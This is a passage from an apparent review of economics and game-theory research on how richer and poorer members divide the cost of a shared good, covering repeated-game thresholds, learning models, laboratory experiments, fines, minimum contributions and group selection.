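where a is 0.8, the part of each unit that comes back to the giver. Under full giving at δ = 0.9, the rich player risks 15 in the first round to gain 5 in each of nine later rounds, a total of 45. They need to be 33% sure of the partner. Under equal amounts they risk 5 to gain 135, and 4% is enough. The poor player needs only 1% for full giving, so what matters is whether the rich player trusts the poor one.

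The next table is a calculation for Game A and does not come from a published study. The last column gives the δ at which the rich player would keep the rule even if they thought the partner was as likely to break it as to keep it.

| Rule (rich gift and poor gift) | Patience threshold | Confidence needed at δ = 0.8 | Confidence needed at δ = 0.9 | δ at which an even chance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
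| Equal amounts (25 and 25) | 0.25 | 8% | 4% | 0.40 |
| Milder regressive (30 and 20) | 0.375 | 15% | 7% | 0.55 |
| Regressive, larger gifts (50 and 25) | 0.50 | 25% | 11% | 0.67 |
| Proportional (75 and 25, or any 3 to 1) | 0.75 | 75% | 33% | 0.86 |
| Mildly progressive (70 and 20) | 0.875 | Not sustainable | 78% | 0.93 |

The more a rule requires the rich to give relative to the poor, the more trust it needs. Along with the temptation to cheat, this is a reason to expect regressive rules in a linear game. But the formula doesn't determine how much trust people have. If both players regard equal shares as the obvious rule, the rich player may well be more than 33% sure that the partner will follow it, and nothing then prevents the proportional rule.

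Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma support the general idea. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derive a critical discount factor that is always higher than the ordinary patience threshold, and their experiment found that it predicts cooperation well. In effect, they ask whether cooperation is worthwhile for someone who gives the partner an even chance of cooperating, as in the last column of the table. The pooled experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette later reviewed gave similar results, but their own earlier experiment (2011) found that cooperation becomes established only under stricter conditions than this kind. Participants in these experiments had equal roles, so the results don't show that the richer player's doubts matter most.

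The experiments give less support to win-stay lose-shift. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) describes a strategy called "Semi-Grim", in which people cooperate after both cooperated, defect after both defected, and choose at random if only one cooperated. *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) finds the same three responses. Under win-stay lose-shift, by contrast, two players who have both withheld start giving again, which is how the simulated pairs recover from mistakes. If people choose with even odds after a slip, they return to full cooperation half the time and end up with none the other half. Real groups may therefore lose a giving rule more easily than the simulated pairs do.

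Players who learn by introspection may also fail to reach these rules. Couto and colleagues show that in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays only if both players cooperate, introspection with strong selection leads to the outcome that is safer under uncertainty. In Game A, their method leads mostly to full giving if δ is above 0.8, players make no mistakes, and they can choose only between the grim strategy and never giving. The poor player usually starts the giving, since trying it costs them only 5. For equal amounts, a δ of 0.4 is enough. With mistakes and 16 strategies, full giving no longer evolves in Game A, so its success with two strategies depends a lot on the short list.

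### The same game with different learners

Two ways of learning can lead to opposite results in the same game, even if everyone wants to earn more. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares introspection with imitation in a single-round linear game in which players differ in how much they can give. It includes cases in which the multiplier is larger than the group size, so players earn more by giving and there is no dilemma.

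Suppose two players can each give 10, the multiplier is 3, and only one of them gives. The pot grows to 30 and each gets 15, so the giver gains 5 and the other gains 15. An introspective player who gave nothing works out that giving would have raised their gain from 15 to 20, and starts giving. An imitator who gave compares 5 with 15 and stops giving. Both players receive the same share of the pot, so their payoffs differ only by the amount the giver gave.

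Foster and colleagues prove that if everyone who gives nothing earns more than everyone who gives, imitators will give at most half of the time in the long run, half being the rate if they chose at random. Imitators did not exceed this limit in any of 56,000 combinations of settings. Introspective players gave more than half of the time in 90% of the cases where the multiplier was larger than the group size, and in none where it was smaller.

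The proof doesn't apply when players compare totals that include large differences in income, because Foster and colleagues leave out of their payoffs what players had to begin with. If the rich player in Game A gives 25 and the poor player gives nothing, they end with 70 and 45. A poor player who copies whoever is better off would then start to give. The same confusion kept the poor giving in the climate simulations by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

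Imitation does much better when people can copy whole conditional strategies. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulates populations of equals who play repeated games in pairs. Players compare themselves with a random other member, copy that member's strategy with a probability like the one in introspection dynamics, and occasionally try a random strategy. In populations of 1,000 where players often tried random strategies, they cooperated nearly all of the time, even when they gave up 95% of what their partner gained. In populations of 100, cooperation often failed. Cooperation usually ends because players become too lenient, and in a large population the constant supply of new strategies slows this drift.

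Nowak's result shows that learning can reach efficient arrangements under much harsher conditions than most earlier simulations suggested. It is less encouraging for a village of fifty households, where the population is small and unequal. In Game A, full giving costs the rich player 75% of what the partner's gift brings them, but costs the poor player only 8%, so a strategy that works well for one may not work well for the other.

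The learning rule also affects the outcome when one donor is enough and each player would rather leave the gift to the other. If players have equal costs, introspection tends to lead to one player giving and the other not, whereas imitation often produces a population with a mix of giving and not giving. If their costs differ, Couto and colleagues find that under strong selection the player with the lower cost always volunteers. When cost is measured by hardship, that is the rich player, so introspection would lead to a rule under which the rich pay for everything.

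In Game B, the choice of learning rule can change which convention wins. Suppose players value money by its logarithm and can choose only between the gifts in the proportional split of 18 and 6 and those in the equal-amounts split of 12 each. Equal amounts won when the method was to count rare mistakes in a large population. But in a calculation for a single pair who learn by introspection, with s = 20, the pair spends about 90% of its time at the proportional split and 9% at equal amounts. At this value of s, a player accepts a change that leaves them a tenth poorer about one time in nine.

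This happens because introspective players seldom try anything that would greatly reduce their payoff. In Game B, the experiment that loses them least is giving too much, since the pair still reaches its target. Under equal amounts, a rich player who gives 18 instead of 12 ends with 38 instead of 44, a loss of 14%. The poor player then discovers that 6 is enough, and the pair has moved to equal shares. To move back, a poor player would have to give 12 instead of 6 and end with 20 instead of 26, a loss of 23%. In the large population, one generous household changes nothing, because the others respond to what the whole class does. The result also depends on players having only two gifts to choose from. Wang and colleagues found that when players could give any whole number, introspection predicted their choices well only if it started from what they had really given in the first round.

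## What rich and poor give in experiments

When experimenters pay some members of a group more than others, the richer members usually put more money into the common pot but a smaller share of what they have. The household surveys from ten countries showed the same pattern. Giving therefore tends to fall between the equal-amounts rule and the proportional rule, and each of the four views of how giving rules arise could plausibly explain this.

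### Twenty-four linear games

A single experiment usually compares equal groups with one kind of unequal group, so it can't show what happens as the income gap grows. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) addresses this by combining the original data from 24 published experiments on linear public goods games, with 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. It counts participants as rich if their income was above their group's median, and as poor otherwise.

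On average, the poor gave 55.3% of their income and the rich gave 43.2%. Members of groups with equal incomes gave 58%, about the same share as the poor, so unequal groups raise less mainly because the rich give a smaller share.

They hold back more as the gap grows. The table shows the gap as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. For two players with 75 and 25, as in Game A, it is 0.25. The shares are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for group size, the number of rounds and other differences between the experiments.

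| Gini coefficient of incomes | Share the poor give | Share the rich give | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56% | 53% | 3.5 |
| 0.125 | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% | 12 |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% | 20 |

The share of their income that the poor give hardly changes. In a group of four where two members earn three times as much as the other two (a Gini coefficient of 0.25), a rich member gives about 2.3 times as much money as a poor one. The ratio would be 1 if everyone gave the same amount and 3 if everyone gave the same share of their income.

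The gap in giving between rich and poor widened with inequality whether participants had earned their incomes or received them by luck, though less clearly in experiments that allowed punishment. In the first round, however, the gap was no larger in very unequal groups than in mildly unequal ones.

The first-round result matters because several explanations imply that the gap should grow with inequality from the start. If some people arrive believing in equal amounts, a rich member who gives 20 on that principle gives 40% of an income of 50 but only 20% of an income of 100. The gap should also grow from the first round if rich members work out in advance how much it is worth giving. The result fits better if most people start by thinking in shares and the rich gradually move away from that. But it is weaker evidence than the rest, because it comes from only 4,289 of the 38,130 choices in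 unequal groups, and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

Suchon and Théroude propose a model in which people care about money and also dislike giving a different share from the one they expect of others. If a person with income e expects others to give the share ŝ, and a is the part of each unit that comes back to the giver, the best share to give is

s = ŝ − (1 − a) × e / (2γ)

where γ measures how much the person dislikes being out of line. Giving a certain share costs a rich member more money, so the rich fall further below what they expect of others. In Game A with γ at 50, the rich player would aim 15 points below the partner's expected share and the poor player 5 points below. To explain why the poor don't give more as inequality rises, Suchon and Théroude add that people become more pessimistic about others in unequal groups.

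The model accounts for the average pattern but fits the first round less well. If rich and poor start with the same expectations, the formula predicts that they will give different amounts from the first round, and that this difference will be larger when their incomes are further apart.

### Giving the same amount

In some groups, rich and poor members give much closer to equal amounts. Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, studied nine groups of four in which two members received 25 tokens a round and two received 50. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member, and everyone knew the game would last ten rounds. Rich and poor members' contributions differed by only about 1.6 tokens, which could easily be chance. As a share of income, the poor gave 11 percentage points more.

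Buckley and Croson had expected the rich to give more than the poor. When a rich member gives a token, they lose half a token and each of the others gains half, which narrows the gap to a poor member by a whole token. People who dislike unequal outcomes should therefore want the rich to give a larger share of their income than the poor. Altruists should at least give more money when they are rich. In the experiment, the rich gave neither a larger share nor more money, and the gap of 25 tokens between rich and poor stayed about as large as it had been before anyone gave.

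Buckley and Croson suggest instead that people want to contribute their fair share, meaning a quarter of whatever the group of four gives. In support, they found that a participant who had given one token less than the group average tended to give about 0.56 tokens more in the next round. But someone who gives unusually little in one round, for any reason, is likely to give more in the next, so part of this increase would have appeared even if participants had ignored what others gave. Buckley and Croson note that reciprocity would also produce it.

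The design may also have favoured equal amounts. After each round, participants learned the average number of tokens their group had invested, but not what the rich or the poor had given or what share of income anyone had given. People who wanted to match others would naturally aim for that average. The unequal groups had 36 participants, too few to show how much this affected the result.

### When the richer player is also more productive

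Hauser and colleagues tested their theory online with 203 pairs, using the five combinations of income and productivity from their simulations.

In the largest single experiment, published in 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated these five versions with smaller incomes and added others. They recruited 1,692 students in Beijing. The 16 treatments covered linear and threshold games, groups of two and four, and different combinations of income and productivity. In the pairs, each participant played once in each role, with a new partner the second time.

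In the linear games, pairs gave about 70% of their income when they were equal in every way, when only their productivities differed, and when the richer player was more productive. They gave significantly less when only their incomes differed, and giving fell to about 55% when the richer player was less productive. In every version with unequal incomes, the rich gave more money than the poor but a smaller share of their income.

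The next table shows how often both players gave everything in the two experiments. The second column compares what the rich player has after a round of full giving to what they would have if nobody gave.

| Version | Rich player's gain from full giving | Hauser and colleagues: rounds of full giving | Wang and colleagues: rounds of full giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal incomes, same productivity (Game A) | 7% | 28.6% | 26.1% |
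| Richer player more productive | 17% | 57.6% | 43.5% |
| Richer player less productive | −3% | 15.9% | 18.3% |

Online workers and Beijing students behaved much alike, and the order matches the prediction from the argument about the richest member. When rich players were more productive, most of those in Hauser and colleagues' experiment gave the same share of their income as the poor player. If the poor player gave all 25, the rich player gave all 75. When rich players were less productive, they often matched only the amount. In 12.4% of those rounds both players gave 25, which was all of the poor player's income and a third of the rich player's.

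Full giving in the last version in the table is harder to explain by self-interest. It happened in about one round in six, even though no threat to stop giving could make it worthwhile for the rich player. Rich players also could not count on making up the loss in the poorer role, because online players kept their roles and the students in Beijing learned only after the first game that they would switch.

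In Game A of Hauser and colleagues' experiment, the rich player's temptation to cheat can't explain why only 28.6% of rounds had full giving. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and after that every further round had a 50% chance. A self-interested rich player would therefore give at most 50 from round 20 on, if the poor player gave 25. That arrangement would be worth 10 a round to the rich player for two rounds on average, or 20 in total, which is more than the 15 gained by cheating on full giving in round 19. A self-interested pair could therefore have kept full giving through the first 19 rounds. Doubt about the partner might explain the low rate.

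### What the fitted preferences mean

To find out what the participants cared about, Wang and colleagues simulated players who learn by introspection, respond to the partner's last gift and have this utility:

payoff − β × |c₁ − c₂| / (larger income) − γ × |c₁/e₁ − c₂/e₂|

β is the weight on equal amounts, and γ is the weight on equal shares. In the linear games, the simulations matched the experiment most closely when β was 0 and γ was 14. By this measure, people cared about equal shares but not about equal amounts.

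In the linear game with incomes of 36 and 12, giving everything costs the rich player 7.2 units, or 12.6 if they are the less productive one. With a γ of 14, giving nothing while the partner gives everything causes them discomfort equal to losing 14 units, so matching the partner's share is the better choice even in a single round. The same is true for both players in all five versions. Any common share, from nothing to everything, is therefore an equilibrium, and the linear game becomes a coordination problem like Game B. Wang and colleagues also needed reciprocity in the model because a taste for equal shares is just as satisfied when both players give nothing. Without reciprocity, the simulated players gave far too little. Real participants gave more after their partner had given more, in every linear version.

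The fitted zero is less conclusive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose β, γ and the strength of selection to match only five numbers, the average surplus in each version. In the two versions with equal incomes, giving equal amounts also means giving equal shares of income, so only the other three averages help distinguish the two weights.

In the threshold games, many combinations of weights fitted about equally well, and all of them put some weight on both principles. One of the best had β at 18 and γ at 94. Taken literally, these weights mean that two players in Game B who each give 12 suffer a discomfort of about 63 units when the reward is 20. Some real pairs settled on that split, so the weights are better read as a summary of choices than as a measure of feelings. A single pair of weights for all ten versions, 4 and 20, fitted less well and overstated how successful unequal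 pairs were in threshold games.

### When the group has to reach a target

Threshold games allow a cleaner test of the rich player's temptation to give less, because a player who gives too little loses the reward at once. If that temptation were the main reason the rich give a smaller share of their income, the gap between rich and poor should have shrunk in these games, but it did not. In the earlier experiment on Game B, the rich gave 39% of their income and the poor 61%, although the rich would still have gained from giving half.

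The 2026 study found the same in threshold games, except when the richer player was also three times as productive. The rich player then gave a larger share of their income than the poor player, as well as more money. Wang and colleagues had not predicted this, but it may have happened because the poor player's contribution saved the rich player little. The pair needed to raise 60, with each unit from the rich player counting as three. If both gave half of their income, the rich player paid 18 and the poor player 6. The rich player could also reach 60 alone by paying 20, only 2 more. In a substantial proportion of pairs, only the rich player gave. Most often, though, both players still gave half of their income, which together was 4 units more than the rich player would have paid alone.

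Unequal incomes made all threshold games less successful, whoever was more productive. Pairs missed or overshot the target mainly in the early rounds, while groups of four, with two players of each kind, kept doing so in later rounds. In linear games with four players, groups in which the rich were more productive still created the largest surplus, but they gave about the same share of income as groups in which the rich were less productive.

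In *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues asked 240 online participants what would be fair before they played a game in groups of four. Two members of each group started with £20 and two with £10. Each group had to raise £30 over ten rounds, and each member could give nothing, £0.75 or £1.50 per round. If the group fell short, each member had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money.

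If everyone had given half their income, the group would have raised exactly enough, and all participants had just answered a question about how much each member had to give on average. Yet the totals they considered fair came to between 37% and 38% of income for the rich and less than half for the poor. A group that acted on the average answer would have raised less than £25. Participants also tended to favour their own side. Nearly a third of the rich thought the poor should give the larger share. Nearly a quarter of the poor thought the rich should, compared with 7% of the rich.

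Most groups reached the target anyway, because people gave more than they had called fair. The rich gave 47.6% of their income and the poor 62.3%. It made no detectable difference whether participants had earned their incomes in an arithmetic task, won them in a lottery or didn't know which. The poor gave about 27 percentage points more of their income in successful groups than in failed ones, while for the rich the difference was less than 9 points. Even in pounds, most of the extra money came from the poor.

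If members had acted only in their own interest, each would have given half their money. If nobody gives, a rich member keeps £10 on average and a poor member £5. A rich member who gives more than £10, or a poor member who gives more than £5, therefore does worse than if nobody gave, and these limits add up to exactly £30. Poor members of successful groups gave well over £5 and kept only about a third of their £10. They may have preferred a small sum for certain to an even chance of a larger one. Giving over ten rounds also made it easier to exceed the limit. A poor member who has already given £4 has £6 left, which is worth £3 on average if the group fails, so giving up to £3 more makes sense, even though the total would then be £7.

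The richer members faced the same pressure but mostly held back. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2017) reports the same behaviour over a wider range of incomes, in a climate game played at a games fair in Barcelona. Groups of six players, who each had between €20 and €60, had to raise €120 in ten rounds or face a 90% chance of losing the rest of their money. Every group succeeded. The poorest players gave 71.4% of their money and the richest 46.6%, although the groups would have reached the target if everyone had given half. About four in five of the richest gave less than half. The Gini coefficient within the unequal groups rose from 0.18 to 0.35.

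The richest players gave far less than the maximum that would have been worthwhile. A player with €60 in a group that gives nothing can expect to keep €6, so paying up to €54 to secure success would have made sense. The rules allowed them to give up to €40, and they gave about €28.

Two thirds of participants agreed afterwards that people should give in proportion to their starting money. Those who agreed firmly gave less than the others, and the difference was clearest among the rich. Players with €60 who firmly supported proportional giving gave €2.60 a round, or 43% of their money, while the other €60 players gave €3.05, or 51%. Some of the firm supporters may have adopted the principle afterwards without noticing that they had broken it.

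The four experiments with figures for both classes line up as follows.

| Experiment | Rich income ÷ poor income | How much larger a share the poor gave | Rich gift ÷ poor gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and Croson, linear | 2 | 11 points | About 1 |
| Malthouse and colleagues, threshold | 2 | 15 points | 1.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, Game B | 3 | 22 points | 1.9 |
| Vicens and colleagues, threshold (€60 and €20) | 3 | 25 points | 2.0 |

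### How the four views fit

The limit on what the richest member will give explains much of this. It predicts that the rich will give a larger sum but a smaller share whenever people are moderately patient, and it explains why rich players give so much more when their gifts are productive. It also implies that the rich give a smaller share as they get richer, since the limit depends on what the poor give. But the gap is just as wide in threshold games, where the limit was well above what the rich gave. Buckley and Croson's linear game had a known last round, so the limit strictly predicts no giving at all. A self-interested player has no reason to give in round ten, the last, so nobody has a reason to give in round nine to keep the others giving, and so on back to the first round.

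A mix of people with two different ideas of fairness could produce the same averages. If some people give equal amounts and others equal shares, the rich will on average give more money but a smaller share of their income than the poor, even if no individual follows a rule in between. The threshold games support this, since giving half of one's income was the most common choice while other pairs settled on equal amounts. The first round of the linear games counts against it, because the mix should already have produced a wider gap between rich and poor in more unequal groups. The principles people state also predict their gifts poorly, as the players with €60 showed.

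Learning within the game explains the timing better. Players who start from similar shares and then adjust will drift apart, because each percentage point costs the rich more money. In the earlier calculation for a single round of Game A, with players who learn by introspection, the rich player gave 18% of income on average (13.5 units) and the poor player 38% (9.5 units). The rich player again gave a larger sum but a smaller share, with no threat or idea of fairness in the model. In threshold games, the poor seem to be the first to give more when the target is in danger, as they are in models where rich and poor learn separately and failure hurts the poor more. But people in these experiments mostly learned from their own small group and couldn't see how rich or poor people behaved in other groups, so the experiments don't test whether each class forms its own custom.

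The experiments provide the least evidence about which conventions rare mistakes select. The theory of that selection can favour equal amounts in Game B, although half of income was the more common choice in the laboratory. Twenty rounds with one partner are too few to test this long-run prediction.

### Varying the length of play

Running Game A with different chances of another round could separate the richest member's limit from the fairness explanations. If the poor player gives all 25, a self-interested rich player will give up to 30 when the chance is 30%, up to 50 when it is 50%, and all 75 when it is 90%. Whatever the chance, a rich player who believes in equal shares should give three times as much as the poor player, and one who believes in equal amounts should give the same amount as the poor player. The experimenter would compare the ratio of the two gifts among pairs that keep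 giving, rather than the total, because people give less in short games for many reasons.

The limit is only a maximum, so the clearest evidence would be which rules break down. At a 50% chance of another round, pairs that start by giving equal shares of their incomes should stop cooperating or shift towards smaller gifts from the rich player, while pairs that start by giving equal amounts should keep doing so. If both kinds of pair lasted equally well, the rich player's temptation to give less would not be what limits their giving.

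None of the experiments in this section varied the expected number of rounds, and no other study of unequal incomes and a common pot appears to have done so. Hauser and colleagues varied it only in their simulations. Wang and colleagues used 20 to 25 rounds in every linear game. Suchon and Théroude's data include games of between one and 40 rounds, but they use the number of rounds only as a control. They could use the data to check whether the gap between rich and poor narrows in longer games, although a long game with a known last round differs from one that may always continue.

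The closest evidence comes from Charness and Genicot's experiment on sharing luck, in which participants sent more when another round was more likely. But the giver changed from round to round, so the result doesn't show that the length of a relationship changes how rich and poor divide a common cost.

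## What makes a sharing rule last

In most of the models so far, people protect a giving rule by refusing to give once somebody breaks it, which also hurts everyone who kept the rule. In Game A, this threat can't hold the rich player to equal shares when δ is below 0.75. Real groups have other ways to keep a rule going. They fine and shame each other, set minimum payments, compete with neighbouring groups, or carry on as they always have.

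These supports help tell the four views apart. If the richest member's temptation to stop giving limits which rules last, then anything that makes stopping less worthwhile should let fairer rules survive, whatever people think of them. If people already have ideas of fairness, they should use the same supports to protect some rules and not others.

### Fines between members

Reuben and Riedl ran an experiment with 210 participants in Amsterdam, who played a linear game in fixed groups of three for ten rounds. Each point in the pot normally paid half a point to every member. In some groups, members could fine each other after seeing what everyone had given. It cost 1 point to take 3 points from someone, and participants never learned who had fined them. The groups came in four kinds:

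- In equal groups, everyone had an income of 20.
- In capped groups, one member had 40 and the others had 20, but nobody could give more than 20.
- In uncapped groups, the incomes were the same, but the rich member could give all 40.
- In unequal-benefit groups, everyone had 20, but one member got 0.75 from each point in the pot.

Another 225 students, who took no part in the experiment, said as neutral arbitrators how much each member ought to give. For every kind of group, the most common answer was that everyone should give as much as they could. This answer was chosen by 59% for equal groups, 50% for capped, 39% for uncapped and 31% for unequal-benefit groups. The table shows what the students said the other two members should give if one gave less than the maximum. A dash means that the rule is the same as equal amounts.

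| Kind of group | Equal amounts | Same share of income | In proportion to benefit | Equal final earnings | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 74% | – | – | – | 26% |
| Capped | 32% | 24% | – | 14% | 30% |
| Uncapped | 12% | 36% | – | 26% | 26% |
| Unequal-benefit | 16% | – | 24% | 29% | 31% |

Most respondents had a recognisable principle, but they agreed on one only when the members were identical.

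These opinions had very little effect on their own. Giving held up for all ten rounds with fines, but without them it fell in every kind of group, and in the last five rounds the rich member of an uncapped group gave about 4 of their 40 points.

| Kind of group | Rich or favoured member gives | Each other member gives | Rule the fines enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 16.2 | Equal amounts |
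| Capped | 15.3 | 15.7 | Equal amounts |
| Uncapped | 28.3 | 15.4 | Same share of income |
| Unequal-benefit | 14.6 | 12.2 | Disputed |

About 40% of the groups with fines reached full giving in at least half of the rounds. For the other groups, Reuben and Riedl estimated which ratio of gifts best predicted who fined whom. In uncapped groups, the poorer members fined as if the rich member owed about 2.2 times what they themselves gave, and the rich member fined as if each of the others owed a little over half of the rich member's gift. Both sides were enforcing roughly equal shares. In unequal-benefit groups, the favoured member tried to enforce equal gifts, while the others fined as if that member owed twice what they gave, which would have equalised earnings. This last estimate is less certain, because it moved towards equal gifts when the researchers included the groups that had reached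 full giving.

Where neighbours can punish, the richest member's interest no longer sets the limit, as the uncapped groups show. If the rich member gives 20 and the others give 10 each, everyone gets 20 back from the pot. The rich member gains nothing from this rule, so the others can't sway them by threatening to stop giving. Yet the rich members gave 71% of their income, against 77% for the others. By the published averages, a rich member ended a typical round with about 36 points after paying fines and fining others, and would have had 40 if nobody had given anything.

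It also doesn't determine which rule people enforce. Capped and uncapped groups had the same incomes, but in capped groups both rich and poor members enforced equal amounts, although this left the rich member with far more. The cap didn't force this outcome, because in the groups that fell short of full giving, the rich member gave only about 13 of a possible 20. A village that collects days of labour instead of money sets a similar cap, since a rich household has about as many working days as a poor one. The form of contribution may therefore determine whether neighbours expect equal amounts or equal shares of income.

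In both kinds of group with unequal incomes, members enforced the rule that survey respondents had chosen most often. We would expect this if people's ideas of fairness come before the learning, although the most popular answer never had more than 36% support. We would then also expect trouble where opinions are most divided, as in the unequal-benefit groups.

### Rich by luck or by effort

The Amsterdam experiment assigned high incomes by chance. A 2022 experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether people punish differently when the rich have earned their position. Groups of four played 30 rounds with fines. Two members received 70 units a round and the other two received 30. In some groups the computer assigned these incomes at random, and in others the higher incomes went to the two members who did best at a dull task of positioning sliders on a screen.

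The pot paid less for each extra unit as it grew, so a group earned the most when its members gave 100 in total. They could each give 25, or they could each give half their income (35 from richer members and 15 from poorer ones), or they could give 45 and 5, which would equalise earnings. As in Game B, these divisions were equally efficient.

| How members got their incomes | Each rich member gives | Each poor member gives |
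|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.2 (49%) | 14.0 (47%) |
| By effort | 30.3 (43%) | 13.8 (46%) |

With 29 groups, the gap between 34.2 and 30.3 could be chance, so the fines are better evidence. For each unit by which a rich member fell short of half their income, the punishment averaged 1.00 when incomes were random but 0.53 when members had earned them. Poor members who fell short got no such leniency. The groups treated equal shares as the standard in both cases, but they were more tolerant of rich members giving less when those members had earned their income. Malthouse and colleagues found that the source of income made no difference, but their participants could not punish each other, so this kind of leniency could not have shown up.

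If villagers believe that their richer neighbours worked for what they have, fines could support a mildly regressive rule even though everyone would call equal shares fair.

### Agreeing on a rule by talking

Members who disagree can also discuss the matter. In *Equality Concerns and the Limits of Self-Governance in Heterogeneous Populations* (Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval, 2015), groups of six in Lyon could talk four times during a 20-round linear game. Everyone had an income of 20. In unequal groups, the participants who had done better at an earlier encoding task got 0.4 from each unit in the pot, and the others got 0.2. After each round, members could pay 0.5 to reward another member with 1.5.

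Rewards alone achieved little. Unequal groups gave an average of 7 of their 20 units when they couldn't talk and 14 when they could. Groups whose members all got 0.3 from the pot gave nearly everything.

Of the 17 unequal groups that could talk, 16 settled on a rule and kept giving, so failure to agree does not explain why the unequal groups fell behind. Only four of the 16 chose to give everything, which creates the most money but leaves high-return members with 48 and low-return members with 24 before rewards. Six had high-return members give 20 and the others 5, which equalises earnings before rewards at 30. The remaining six chose other rules, and three of these had the two sides give 20 and 10, in line with what each got from the pot.

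Gangadharan and colleagues are puzzled that groups didn't give everything and then use rewards to compensate the low-return members. Their limits on rewards may explain this. Nobody could gain more than 20 a round from rewards, so after full giving a low-return member could finish with 44 at most. If the group instead gave 20 and 5, and everyone then exchanged rewards evenly, each member would finish with about 43. A group that insisted on equal earnings therefore had almost nothing to gain from giving everything and compensating afterward.

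The groups in Amsterdam fought over a difference in benefits that the groups in Lyon mostly resolved by talking. The agreements lasted even though many gave neither side what it wanted, which is some evidence that a group needs a settled rule more than an ideal one. Members in Lyon differed in their benefits but not in their incomes, so the experiment doesn't show which rule rich and poor members would have agreed on.

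### A compulsory minimum

A group with some authority over its members can require a minimum contribution and let them decide whether to give more. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2017) compares three such minimums among participants with unequal incomes. One required the same amount from everyone, another the same share of income, and the third, a progressive minimum, a larger share from the rich. In earlier experiments without a minimum, participants had tended to give equal shares of their incomes.

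In the study, participants treated the minimum as a guide to what they ought to give, so it could raise giving overall. The progressive minimum raised giving the most. Under it, richer participants gave a larger share of their income than poorer ones, rather than the usual equal share, and the groups' earnings were the most equal.

A calculation for Game A suggests why a progressive minimum might work better even among people who care only about money. Suppose an authority collects 20 units each round and leaves the players free to give more. If cooperation breaks down, they can withhold only the voluntary part. The rich player then keeps giving everything if

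δ ≥ (75 − rich minimum) / (4 × (25 − poor minimum))

| Minimum | Rich must give | Poor must give | Rich and poor end with if nobody gives more | Patience threshold for full giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 75 and 25 | 0.75 |
| Same amount | 10 (13%) | 10 (40%) | 81 and 31 | None |
| Same share | 15 (20%) | 5 (20%) | 76 and 36 | 0.75 |
| Progressive | 18 (24%) | 2 (8%) | 73 and 39 | 0.62 |

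The equal minimum ends voluntary cooperation because it takes away much of what the poor player could threaten to withhold and leaves the rich player with 81, more than the 80 they would get from full giving. The proportional minimum changes nothing. Under the progressive minimum, the rich player saves less by cheating, and the poor player can still threaten to withhold nearly as much as before.

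The weakness of this support is that somebody has to collect the minimum. A village head without a court can announce a minimum, but if the richest household refuses to pay, the neighbours have to enforce it as they would any other rule. To the extent that an authority can compel payment, the rule has not arisen from learning or selection among the members.

### Groups that outcompete their neighbours

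A rule may also last because groups that keep it displace groups that don't. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002), in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, simulate this for bands of early human foragers. Some people in the model are altruists, who pay 1 to give a partner 2, and the rest give nothing. A band may also have a sharing custom, under which everyone puts a fraction t of what they have earned into a pot that the band divides equally. Each generation goes through the same steps:

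1. Members of each band pair up, and the altruists help their partners.
2. The band pools the fraction t and divides it. People then have children in proportion to what they end up with, on top of a basic income of 10.
3. A few children turn out differently from their parents, and customs also change a little by chance.
4. A fifth of the people move to another band.
5. Each band has a one in four chance of entering a war. The band with the larger total earnings wins, and its descendants take over the losers' land.
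6. The enlarged band splits in two, and both halves keep the winners' custom.

Within a band, altruists have fewer children than the others because they pay a cost that the others save. Sharing shrinks this difference by the fraction t. Between bands, altruists have the advantage, because a band with many of them earns more. If c is the cost of helping and b the benefit, the equation that Bowles and colleagues use implies that, without wars, altruism spreads when

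(variance between bands) / (variance within bands) > (1 − t) × c / (b − c)

The variance between bands measures how much they differ in their share of altruists, and the variance within bands measures how mixed each one is. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the right-hand side is 1 − t. Bands have to differ from each other as much as people differ within them if nobody shares, but only half as much if people share half of their earnings.

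Wars greatly increase the advantage of altruistic bands, and in the simulations they lowered the required ratio to 0.25 even without sharing. But the actual ratio averaged only 0.13, and altruists made up 6% of the population. Bowles and colleagues then let two customs evolve, sharing and a tendency for altruists to pair up with each other. The required ratio fell to about 0.13, and altruists rose to 52% of the population. With both customs, altruists could be in the majority in bands of just over 20, compared with 8 without them, and could withstand a migration rate of 21% per generation instead of 13%.

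These conditions are plausible for early foragers but hard to confirm. Bowles and colleagues cite a median band size of 19 among 235 recorded foraging groups and an average migration rate of 22% in 13 simple societies. The result depends heavily on how often bands fought each other tens of thousands of years ago, which is mostly guesswork. In one simulation, altruism collapsed when the chance of war fell for long enough.

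The sharing custom wasn't permanent either. In the model, it hurts the band because people may work less if they have to share. Once altruists were common, bands that shared less won more wars, and the custom faded. Altruism then collapsed too, until sharing happened to rise again.

The model doesn't cover lasting differences in income. Everyone has the same basic income, and earnings differ only because of people's behaviour and whom they happen to meet. Bowles and colleagues also assume that members obey the sharing custom, perhaps out of fear of ostracism, so the model leaves out the temptation a permanently rich member might have to break it. They consider only a proportional custom, in which everyone pays the same fraction of their earnings. Equal payments would change nothing here, because people who all pay in the same sum and get back an equal share end up where they started.

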